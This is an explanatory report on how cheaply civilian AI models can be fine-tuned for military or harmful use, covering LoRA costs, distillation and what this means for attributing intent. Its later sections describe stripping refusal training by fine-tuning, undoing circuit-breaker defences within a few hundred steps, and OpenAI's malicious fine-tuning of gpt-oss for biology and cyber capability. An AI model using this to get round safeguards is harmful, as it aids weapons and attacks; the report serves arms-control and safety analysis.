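# Cheap fine-tuning of civilian AI models for military or harmful use, and what it does to attribution

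## Base models, fine-tuning and the question of intent

Developers train a general image-recognition model on a very large collection of labelled photographs until it can tell a bus from a dog, and nothing about the result is military. If someone then trains it further on satellite pictures of missile launchers, it learns to find them. This extra training needs far less data than the original training, because much of what the model has learned about edges, shapes and textures carries over.

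AI developers call this extra training fine-tuning, an ordinary technique with thousands of harmless uses. It concerns people who work on arms control because a government or a small group can take a model that somebody else built at great expense for civilian customers and cheaply adapt it for military or harmful use. That government's intentions are then hard to work out from outside, because the expensive part of the model, which outsiders are most likely to know about, was built for civilian use.

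The missile example has a real counterpart. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The team, based at the University of Missouri, started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. They trained it further on satellite pictures of just 101 missile sites, all outside the search area, and 404 pictures of nearby ground with no site on it. To enlarge this small set, they generated thousands of altered copies of each picture. They trained other networks to spot parts of a site, such as launch pads and the vehicles that carry and fire the missiles, using about 2,700 example images of the vehicles.

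The site detector located all 16 known sites, but it flagged 354 candidate locations in total, many of them false alarms. To cut the errors by more than 85 per cent, the team needed the part detectors and a method for combining their results. The fine-tuned network was one component of a working system, so conversion took more than a single cheap step.

*Poaching Hotspot Identification Using Satellite Imagery* (2025) describes a civilian project that also took networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on satellite images, in this case to predict where poachers strike. One of its networks, ResNet-50, is a smaller version of the ResNet-101 used in an earlier search for the same Chinese missile sites. Someone who knew only which pre-trained network each project started from could not have told which project was about poaching and which was about missiles.

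### What training changes, and who can change it

A neural network consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights, and large language models have billions. Training sets the weights. A program repeatedly feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

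Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of training, and it uses very large, general datasets. Language models usually learn to predict the next word in text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights on a smaller, chosen dataset. Some cheaper variants, such as LoRA, leave the original weights unchanged and train a small added set. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. The base model is whatever model someone starts from when fine-tuning. Its developers have often already fine-tuned it before release, partly to make it more useful and partly to teach it to decline harmful requests.

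Who can fine-tune a model depends on who holds the weights. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* defines an open-weight model as one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it locally. By the OECD's count in spring 2025, over half of commercially available models were open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access only through an app or a programming interface, where the company can watch for misuse and cut people off. Some companies have also let customers fine-tune closed models on the company's own servers, where it can inspect the training data.

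Developers permanently give up that control when they publish a model's weights, because they cannot recall the model afterwards, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. Users can get past its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it or by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests so that the safeguards don't block them. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so someone who wants a model to convert can get one with fairly recent capabilities.

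### Four questions behind one word

In discussions of cyberattacks, attribution usually means identifying the culprit. For converted models, the word covers four questions that are easy to confuse: which base model the converted model came from (its lineage), how it was changed, who changed it, and for what purpose. The change might be teaching the model to find launchers, removing its refusals, or only altering its tone.

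The Missouri detector's origin, function, makers and purpose are public because the team published a paper. If an investigator instead found the network's weights on a seized laptop with no paper, comparing them with public models might show which model it was built from, and running it on test images would show that it responds to missile sites. Neither test would identify who made it. Even knowing who made it might not reveal the purpose, since an air force choosing targets, an inspector checking a treaty and a newspaper following a military build-up could all want a model that finds launchers.

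A model's lineage can be evidence of its purpose or who made it, but only with extra assumptions. The inference that causes the most trouble is that a model fine-tuned from a civilian base model is probably for civilian use too. A related mistake is to treat the company that released the base model as the author of whatever strangers later made from it.

### Telling military from civilian technology

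Arms control had to deal with this problem long before AI. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* counts software as well as physical goods, following the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement. Nearly every technology fits this definition, including trucks, so *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) asks in what ways technologies are dual-use and proposes two dimensions, distinguishability and integration.

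Distinguishability is the relative ease of detecting whether a state is pursuing military or civilian activities. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes, and it helps to assess a fine-tuned model on each.

The most concrete way to tell military from civilian technology is by physical properties, such as size and other detectable signatures. Warships look different from merchant ships, but some lethal biological agents with peaceful uses are microscopic. Instruments may detect differences that the eye can't. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. They argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts would generally accept.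 If the missile project and the poaching project had fine-tuned the same network, each would have produced a file of numbers of about the same size.

A second attribute is the development pathway, meaning whether the military and civilian versions need different equipment and production methods. For converted models, the pathways are the same throughout pre-training and differ only at fine-tuning, the last and cheapest stage. In a paper described in AI Now Institute's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker draw attention to companies that are offering militaries models pre-trained on commercial data.

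Doctrine and deployment can also reveal that a programme is military. In the 1970s, American and Soviet civilian rockets stood above ground at large launch centres, while military missiles sat in underground silos on isolated ranges. Deployment may distinguish military from civilian AI better than other attributes do, because a model running inside an air-defence network is evidently in military use, but this helps only if someone can observe it there.

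The last factor is how fast a state can convert a civilian capability to military use, because faster conversion gives others less time to notice. In the online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe grade air defence as slow to convert because its military requirements are much more demanding than those for civilian radar and rockets. Retraining a network on a few thousand images is quick by comparison, though fitting it into a weapon may not be.

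Vaynman and Volpe weigh the attributes case by case, without a formula, to reach a grade of high or low, so another coder might reasonably disagree about some technologies.

The other dimension, integration, is how widely a technology is used within armed forces and the civilian economy, judged by its range of uses and its marginal cost. It affects how much an inspection would give away. Nuclear technology has low integration. It is expensive, has a few important uses, and is mostly separate from everything else, so a rival who visits a reactor learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Drones are highly integrated. An inspector who enters a civilian drone factory to check that nobody is arming the drones may learn trade secrets and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

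Distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs, and integration determines how much secret information that monitoring exposes. Vaynman and Volpe combine the two to define four situations, which they compare with 29 historical episodes involving weapons from early firearms to cyber tools.

| Situation | Distinguishability | Integration | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
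| Permissive zone | High | Low | Long-range rockets after 1970; space technology before 1970 | Agreements, with little trouble from the technology itself |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Aircraft, warships, artillery | Mostly agreements, checked by each side's own intelligence or by limited inspections |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Nuclear and chemical technology; long-range rockets before 1970 | Intrusive inspection for nuclear and chemical technology; rocket deals failed |
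| Dead zone | Low | High | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

In the dead zone, a state needs close inspection to be sure that a rival is complying, but such inspection would harm the rival too much for it to agree. Five episodes fall in this zone. Only one produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no verification protocol. This evidence is suggestive but limited, and one of the five episodes, motor vehicles, is hardly a case where states tried hard to reach an agreement and failed.

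How easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart can change over time, as it did with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans could not tell which rockets were military. The United States asked for on-site inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space launchers had become bigger and stayed on open pads, while military missiles had gone into silos. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and limits on missiles followed. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the change in the rockets rather than to better satellites. If they are right, distinguishability depends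 partly on how states choose to build and deploy a technology, and it can fall as well as rise. Cheap fine-tuning lowers it because military and civilian models can share the same development path for longer.

AI is not one of the 29 episodes because Vaynman and Volpe restricted their cases to weapons and the platforms that carry them, which leaves out components and general enablers. They graded a few of the excluded technologies for illustration, and rated both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. They expected military AI to fall into this dead zone too, with any sign of its end use hidden in the code. The absence of treaties on computers lends little support to that forecast because, as they say, states had little to gain from limiting such technologies.

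### Hickey's argument about fine-tuning data

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the idea of distinguishability to foundation models, large models that serve as a base for many tasks. Hickey argues that states will want these models for their economies and that the same models will strengthen their armed forces, so rivals will have to guess which purpose a given programme serves. A state that mistakes a civilian programme for a military one may arm in response, and the other state may then arm as well. Scholars of international relations call this spiral the security dilemma.

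Hickey wrote the paper at OpenAI, and Lawfare's contributor page, *Alan Hickey*, lists the author as a research scientist on the company's Geopolitics Team. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment. OpenAI has a stake in one part of that argument, because its main products are closed models and Hickey holds that companies' safety measures and usage rules help keep civilian and military use apart, while users of open models can undo them. This stake is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though not to dismiss the argument.

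Where Vaynman and Volpe grade a whole technology, Hickey grades foundation models at several points in their development: the inputs, the model's capabilities, the system around it and its deployment. The passage on fine-tuning data comes under inputs. It is two short paragraphs long, cites nothing, and makes four claims that are better kept apart:

1. Fine-tuning needs far less data than pre-training.
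2. Someone can therefore change a model's capabilities at low cost, and could convert a civilian model to military use.
3. This low cost makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish military from civilian use.
4. Inspecting the fine-tuning data reveals more about the actor than inspecting the pre-training data, which is usually more general and much larger.

The claim about cost depends on the claim about data, and the claim about distinguishability depends on the claim about cost. What an inspector can learn from the fine-tuning data is a separate question, because the data could be revealing even if conversion were expensive.

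Using less data makes training cheaper, but it reduces only part of the cost of converting a civilian capability into a military one. As Hickey defines it, that cost also includes research and development for the military application, joining the model to hardware, testing it in a military setting, making it work with existing defence systems, and the time all this takes.

Hickey also offers a rough measure of the whole conversion: the ratio *y*/*x*, where an improvement of *x* per cent in civilian capabilities leads to an improvement of *y* per cent in military ones. If the ratio is close to 1, civilian progress translates almost fully into military power and the two are hard to tell apart. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because models were not reliable enough for many military settings and armed forces would have to test them and train staff to use them. Fine-tuning can therefore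 be cheap while conversion as a whole remains expensive.

Hickey rates the inputs to a model by how well an outsider could tell their civilian use from their military use. Data gets "low", algorithms "very low" and compute (processing power) "low/medium". For comparison, military hardware gets "high".

The rating for algorithms also covers the weights. Developers of closed models guard both, and the weights fit into files small enough to copy or steal without easy detection. Compute rates a little better because it is physical. Chips are general-purpose, but a large training run draws a great deal of power and gives off heat, which satellites and sensors can detect. Daley (2026) applies Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions in *Proving the Negative* and reaches a similarly mixed verdict. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a visible industrial installation, but the same cluster may serve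 permitted research, commercial products, intelligence work and military programmes. This visibility is of limited help with converted models because it comes from the large runs that pre-training requires, and fine-tuning the missile-site detector took nothing on that scale.

Hickey's table rates data as low, which is odd because the text calls data distinguishable in certain contexts and gives fine-tuning as the example. This is probably because the table has only one row for data. Grading pre-training and fine-tuning data together hides the contrast Hickey draws between them.

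If all four claims hold, the base model becomes a poorer guide to intent, and the fine-tuning data becomes the evidence to examine. But that data normally stays with whoever did the fine-tuning, while an outsider can often learn which base model they used, particularly if it is open.

The phrase "about the actor" is also somewhat vague. A folder of labelled launcher images is good evidence of what someone did to a model, and may be evidence of their purpose, but it need not show who they are. Hickey's own test of whether a system is military depends on who the user is, so the same launcher detector, trained on the same 101 sites, is civilian in a university and military in an air force.

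## How a small dataset changes a large model, and what it costs

Anyone can check Hickey's claims about data and cost with some arithmetic. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a civilian language model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 military dialogues. ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Chinese researchers built on one of Meta's Llama models, used a dataset of that size. Assume each dialogue is 500 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word.

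### One run, step by step

The developer first chooses a base model. A bigger one usually performs better but needs more chips. The model's earlier training also matters. Thinking Machines, an American company that sells fine-tuning as a service, lists two kinds in its *Models & Pricing*: raw pre-trained models, which only continue a text, and models that can already hold a conversation. It advises customers with a specific task to start from the second kind.

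Next, the developer prepares examples, each pairing an input with the desired output. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives everyday cases, such as an article and its summary, or a question in English and the matching database query. For a military assistant, a pair might be a question about a radar and a correct answer. The developer sets some examples aside for testing.

Training then runs in a loop. The program feeds the model a question and the start of the desired answer, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program takes the probability of the token that really comes next and uses its negative logarithm as the error. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the error is 1 bit; at one in a thousand it is about 10 bits. For a whole answer the errors add up:

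error = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the question and *y*ₜ is the answer's *t*-th token. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. The program moves the weights a little that way and takes the next batch of examples. The developer has to choose the size of the step, known as the learning rate, and a bad choice can spoil the run. The example assumes three passes through the dataset.

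The last step is to test the model on the examples kept back, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Hickey warns that a biased, poisoned or unrepresentative dataset leads to inaccurate outputs. The test can miss these faults because test examples from the same source share them. A launcher detector trained only on desert sites could pass a test on other desert sites and still fail in a forest.

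### Why little data is enough

Three passes through the dialogues come to 150 million tokens. Meta trained the 13-billion-weight version of its first Llama model on one trillion tokens (*LLaMA*, 2023), more than 6,000 times as many. The small dataset works because the model can already parse a question, keep to a subject and write a paragraph, so training mostly has to change which of its abilities it uses, in what style and on which subjects.

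Some experiments support this picture. Hu and colleagues build on work by Aghajanyan and colleagues (2020), who trained models by adjusting only a small number of controls, each of which changed a random combination of many weights. The models still learned new tasks well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that for a model with 175 billion weights, fewer than 10,000 such controls may be enough for a given task.

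Estimating the amount of information in the dataset leads to a similar conclusion. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts a language model's usual error at around 1 bit per token, so the 50 million tokens of dialogue contain at most about 50 million bits to memorise. The same article cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, 13 billion weights can hold 26 billion bits, and the whole military dataset would take up at most about 0.2 per cent of the model's capacity.

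Fine-tuning can add facts to a model, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide* is too strong as a general rule when it describes fine-tuning as changing only how a model combines what it already knows. The guide itself recommends retraining all the weights when a task needs a deep change in knowledge. Its description is still useful for judging a conversion, because the less a task resembles the pre-training data, the less existing knowledge a small dataset can redirect.

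### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts all 13 billion weights. The chips must store each weight along with its current direction of change and some running averages, often at higher precision, so memory is the first obstacle for someone with little hardware. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that fully fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model takes more than 560 gigabytes and at least eight A100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Fine-tuning the same model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes 145 gigabytes and two chips.

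Much of a language model consists of large grids of weights, or matrices. If *W* is one of them, LoRA keeps it as it is and adds a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *A* and *B* are two thin matrices. Training changes only *A* and *B*. (In practice a constant scales the product *BA*.)

In a 13-billion-weight model of the Llama type, a matrix in the attention layers, which relate each token to the others, has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million weights. At rank 8, *A* has 8 rows and 5,120 columns, and *B* has 5,120 rows and 8 columns. Their product is a full-sized matrix of changes, but together they contain only 2 × 8 × 5,120 = 81,920 numbers. Hu and colleagues often adapted two matrices in each layer. In a model with 40 layers, that means training 81,920 × 2 × 40 = 6,553,600 values, or 0.05 per cent of the model.

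*B* starts as all zeros, so *BA* is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. After training, the developer can add *BA* to *W* permanently, which leaves the model's size and speed unchanged, or keep it as a separate file called an adapter. At two bytes per number, the adapter in the example would take up about 13 megabytes and the base model 26 gigabytes. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

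This makes it easy for very different users to share a base model. One server can keep many adapters in memory and switch between them between requests. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a medical project that fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with rank-8 LoRA. The same server could hold both that medical adapter and a military one for the same model.

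LoRA's low price would be misleading if it gave much worse results than full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues found that it did as well or better on the models they tried. Later results are more mixed, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects several of them. Ding and colleagues (2023) measured an average shortfall of 1.96 points across more than 100 tasks on a small language model. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found wider gaps on code and mathematics. Raising the rank to 256 closed the gap when they trained the model to follow instructions, but not when they continued its pre-training on a large body of text.

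Thinking Machines' experiments explain much of this disagreement. The company varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets as long as the adapters covered all the layers. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, or when the adapters covered only the attention matrices, even with the same number of trained values. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses one rate for both can easily make LoRA look worse than it is. Thinking Machines sells LoRA training and has an interest in the result, but Dettmers and colleagues (2023) had also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when every layer had adapters.

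By these standards the adapter in the example is rather small. University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* cites a rule of thumb from Thinking Machines that an adapter should have at least as many trained values as the training data has tokens of desired output. If half of the 50 million tokens are desired output, the adapter should have at least 25 million values, but it has only 6.6 million. Raising the rank to 64 gives 52 million, still only 0.4 per cent of the model, and it would be better to spread them over all the layers. Using a newer variant of LoRA matters less. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared plain LoRA with several newer variants on a small Google model, and the largest differences were 1.67 per cent on mathematics and 2.15 per cent on code.

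Image networks, like the one in the missile-site detector, show a similar pattern. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), an adapter with 0.26 per cent as many values as the network performed about as well as one 16 times larger, and full fine-tuning did no better. The researchers ran each version three times and the scores varied a good deal between runs, so they could have missed a modest real difference.

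In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structure, even when the resulting models score equally. This difference may interest an investigator who has only the finished model.

### Learning from scores

Some skills are easier to score than to demonstrate. A developer who wants a model to solve hard mathematics problems may have the final answers but no worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

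Thinking Machines estimates that the model learns about 1 bit from each attempt, in effect whether it succeeded. In one of its experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, for a total of about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter can store that much, and LoRA matched full fine-tuning in these tests.

The expense comes from producing the attempts. If each attempt is 1,000 tokens long, 320,000 attempts total 320 million tokens. At Thinking Machines' prices for Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open-weight model, generating them would cost about $190 and training on them another $140. One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions of the same length would cost $4.40. OpenAI charges by time instead, at $100 per hour of training for its o4-mini model, according to its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*.

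The developer also needs a reliable way to score the attempts. This is simple for arithmetic and fairly simple for computer code, which can be run against tests. A plan for a military campaign has no known correct answer to compare it with, and building a simulator good enough to grade one would be a large project.

### The price of the computing

A standard rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

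operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Thinking Machines' article shows where the 6 in the rule comes from. For each token, every weight is used in three steps, each with one multiplication and one addition, which makes six operations. The steps produce the model's output, pass the error back through the layers, and work out how the weight should change. LoRA skips most of the third step for the frozen weights, so it needs slightly more than two thirds as many operations as full fine-tuning. The rule leaves out part of the attention calculation, which can be significant for very long texts.

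Pre-training 13 billion weights on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.8 × 10²² operations. Full fine-tuning on the military dialogues takes 6 × 13 billion × 150 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, which is 0.015 per cent as much. The number of weights cancels out, so this percentage depends only on the two token counts. Today's leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so the same fine-tuning run would be an even smaller fraction of their pre-training. This difference in compute is also why pre-training is much more likely than fine-tuning to exceed the compute thresholds set in law.

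The cost of a given number of operations depends on how fast chips run in practice. *ALLaM* (2024), which describes an Arabic and English language model, gives measured speeds of 135 to 167 trillion operations per second for each A100. The training speed in *LLaMA* works out to about 148 trillion. At 150 trillion, one chip would need roughly 144,000 hours for pre-training and 22 hours for fine-tuning.

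The newer H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even if the H100 ran no faster than an A100, the fine-tuning would cost about $64 and the pre-training about $430,000. Rental prices vary by measure, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53, which would bring the fine-tuning to $77.

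Developers can also pay a company such as Together AI to run the training. Together AI charges for each token it processes, at a rate that depends on the model's size and the training method. CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* listed these rates in May 2026.

| How the developer runs it | Price | Cost of 150 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rented H100 chips, full fine-tuning, 13 billion weights | $2.95 per chip-hour | about $64 |
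| Thinking Machines, LoRA, Qwen3-8B | $0.44 per million tokens | $66 |
| Together AI, LoRA, up to 16 billion weights | $0.48 per million tokens | $72 |
| Together AI, full fine-tuning, up to 16 billion weights | $1.20 per million tokens | $180 |
| Thinking Machines, LoRA, Qwen3.8-27B | $4.103 per million tokens | $615 |
| Thinking Machines, LoRA, Kimi K3.1 Pro | $32 per million tokens | $4,800 |

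Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and is among the strongest open-weight models. Adapting it to the dataset in the example would cost less than a used car. Training a leading model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026).

Few developers get a run right the first time, but twenty attempts on rented H100s would still cost only about $1,300. Running the finished model costs extra. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) advises against using hosted services for sensitive material because the customer has to upload the training data. An armed force with classified data would need its own machines.

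### Getting the data from another model

Writing 100,000 good dialogues is much more work than training on them, but another model can write them through distillation. Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that researchers first used the technique to pack a large model's abilities into a smaller one. Google still makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. Today, developers also commonly use distillation as in this example, with one model, the teacher, writing training data for another, the student.

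Training a model on data from other models is ordinary practice. Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its first model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the cost of human and machine-made preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Human labels cost an estimated $1.30 per pair. When one open model wrote the conversations and another labelled them, the cost fell to 1 or 2 cents. For 100,000 pairs, that is $130,000 against $1,000 to $1,900. The human figure is a low estimate for ordinary crowdworkers, and military specialists would cost much more. But even the machine-made data would cost at least fifteen times as much as the $64 training run.

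Companies that sell access to closed models try to stop customers from using them to train competitors. Toner describes how Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of collecting more than 16 million interactions with its models through over 24,000 accounts. The military example needs 100,000 outputs, under 1 per cent as many, so collecting them would presumably be harder to spot. If the developer ran an open-weight teacher model on its own chips, there would be no account to trace.

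Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale and is only one part of a larger training process. The student model can also pick up the teacher's mistakes. A teacher without access to a navy's classified manuals cannot write accurate dialogues about them, so distillation is most useful for general skills, public knowledge and style. It also complicates lineage, because a model can get some of its abilities from a teacher whose weights it does not contain.

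### What the arithmetic leaves out

*Scrouting* (2026), a civilian project that reported its spending in unusual detail, shows that training can be a small part of the budget. Its developers fine-tuned a model to examine a software repository and decide which coding system should handle a task. The training run cost about $86. Collecting the training labels cost about $370, and evaluation, which included running several expensive commercial models for comparison, cost around $550. The total was roughly $1,000, excluding salaries.

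Data is an even bigger burden for a specialised user than for general developers, who get most pre-training data by scraping the internet, without paying the people who wrote it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that paying them would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run for each of 64 language models. An air force cannot scrape labelled pictures of a rival's newest launchers or conversations about its own secret procedures, so somebody with the right knowledge has to produce them. If an officer spent ten minutes writing or checking each of the 100,000 dialogues, the job would take more than eight years of full-time work, compared with one day of training on the chip.

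Fine-tuning for classified work adds further costs. In AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, Brandon Stackpole, a programme manager in a US Army signal command, describes training a model first on unclassified military material and then on classified libraries, inside "highly secured and expensive" computing centres cut off from the internet. Analysts with security clearances then correct the model and rank its answers. Stackpole considers reliability the biggest challenge and would also require the system to look up and cite documents for each answer, because fine-tuning is not relied on to solve the problem. The article promotes the idea and gives no budget, but nearly every stage uses scarce people or special facilities.

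Using a model in a weapon or command system also adds integration and testing costs, which Hickey counts as part of conversion. One of Hickey's examples is Aegis, the US Navy's missile-defence system. A general model might learn to predict the paths of missiles that Aegis was not built to stop, but the interceptors would still have the same range, and extending it would probably take new hardware.

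The largest cost therefore depends on what the developer is making. For a chatbot that only has to produce harmful text, the main expense is likely to be the data, and if another model writes it, the whole job may cost a few thousand dollars or less. For an unclassified military assistant, the largest costs are probably data and testing, as they were in *Scrouting*. For a classified one, they are likely to be cleared staff and secure computing. If the model has to guide a weapon, integration and testing very probably cost more than everything else, though neither Hickey nor Stackpole gives a figure for them. Fine-tuning is cheap in all these cases, as Hickey claims, but the whole conversion is cheap mainly for software that works by itself. An outsider is also more likely to notice the expensive parts of a weapons programme, such as trials on a test range, than a day's work on a rented chip.

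## What fine-tuning can and cannot add for harmful uses

People often use "repurposing" for three kinds of fine-tuning whose costs and chances of success differ greatly. Suppose someone asks an open-weight chatbot to break into a company's network and it doesn't do so. If the model is capable of the attack but refuses, fine-tuning has to remove the refusals. If it can describe each kind of attack but fails after a few steps when carrying one out, fine-tuning has to draw out a skill it partly has. If its developer removed material on hacking from the pre-training data, fine-tuning has to add knowledge the model lacks.

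### Removing refusals

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, and other people can undo this with more fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a handful of harmful examples was enough. Ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. A model that has stopped refusing is therefore poor evidence that anyone intended this, since a company that fine-tuned a chatbot for customer service might have caused it by accident.

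Refusals seem to be fragile because refusal training changes little of what the model knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact. A little more fine-tuning can then bring those abilities back.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive this kind of tampering. One of the better methods, circuit breaking, trains the model to disrupt its own internal processing when a harmful subject comes up. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the published defences in 2025, they found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred training steps, and sometimes within a few dozen. In their own tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons.

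In the same tests, training a model with 6.9 billion weights for about 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At that speed, a few hundred steps would take about half an hour and cost a few dollars in rented computing.

Before releasing gpt-oss, a much larger model, in August 2025, OpenAI's staff trained a version of it to stop refusing unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this extra round of training brought the refusal rate close to zero without reducing the model's general abilities. They also note that other people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a user often only needs to download one.

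Some newer models take even less work to misuse. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or to attack networks. On this evidence, refusals in an open-weight model may deter a casual user, but they hardly slow down someone willing to spend an afternoon getting around them.

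### Drawing out skills: OpenAI's attack on its own model

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which gives the user access to whatever the model can already do. It can also be used to try to make the model better at something harmful. Wallace and colleagues tested this second use on gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning and did not release either version.

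They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $6.2 million at the $2.95 hourly rental price used earlier. An attacker with even $1 million could spend about a sixth of that on fine-tuning. The experiment is better evidence of the upper end of what fine-tuning can do than of what a $64 run can do, but if an attacker with this budget gains little, one with a small budget will probably gain less.

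OpenAI trained both versions with reinforcement learning and compared the results with its threshold for "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

#### Biology

For the biology version, Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals and trained it to use a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing raised scores on biological tests. They added specialist questions from public and internal collections. In early trials, the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they also made a dataset of procedures with deliberate errors.

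They compared this version with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, in a form that did not refuse. They also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The comparison with human experts was mixed:

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about stages of a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
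| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% for the experts' most common answer; 63% for a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Lower | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Lower | Lower |

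The large improvement came on the long written answers, where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer and the fine-tuned version beat the expert score. Much of the apparent new capability on this test was therefore already in the released model but hidden by refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's gains to the browser and the removal of refusals. The model remained below the experts at finding errors in procedures, which is closer to what a person needs in a laboratory, even though the team had made training data for that purpose.

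The one-point lead over o3 is also too small to matter. In the model card, o3 comes first on that test as well, though the card describes the final release and Wallace and colleagues used a slightly earlier version.

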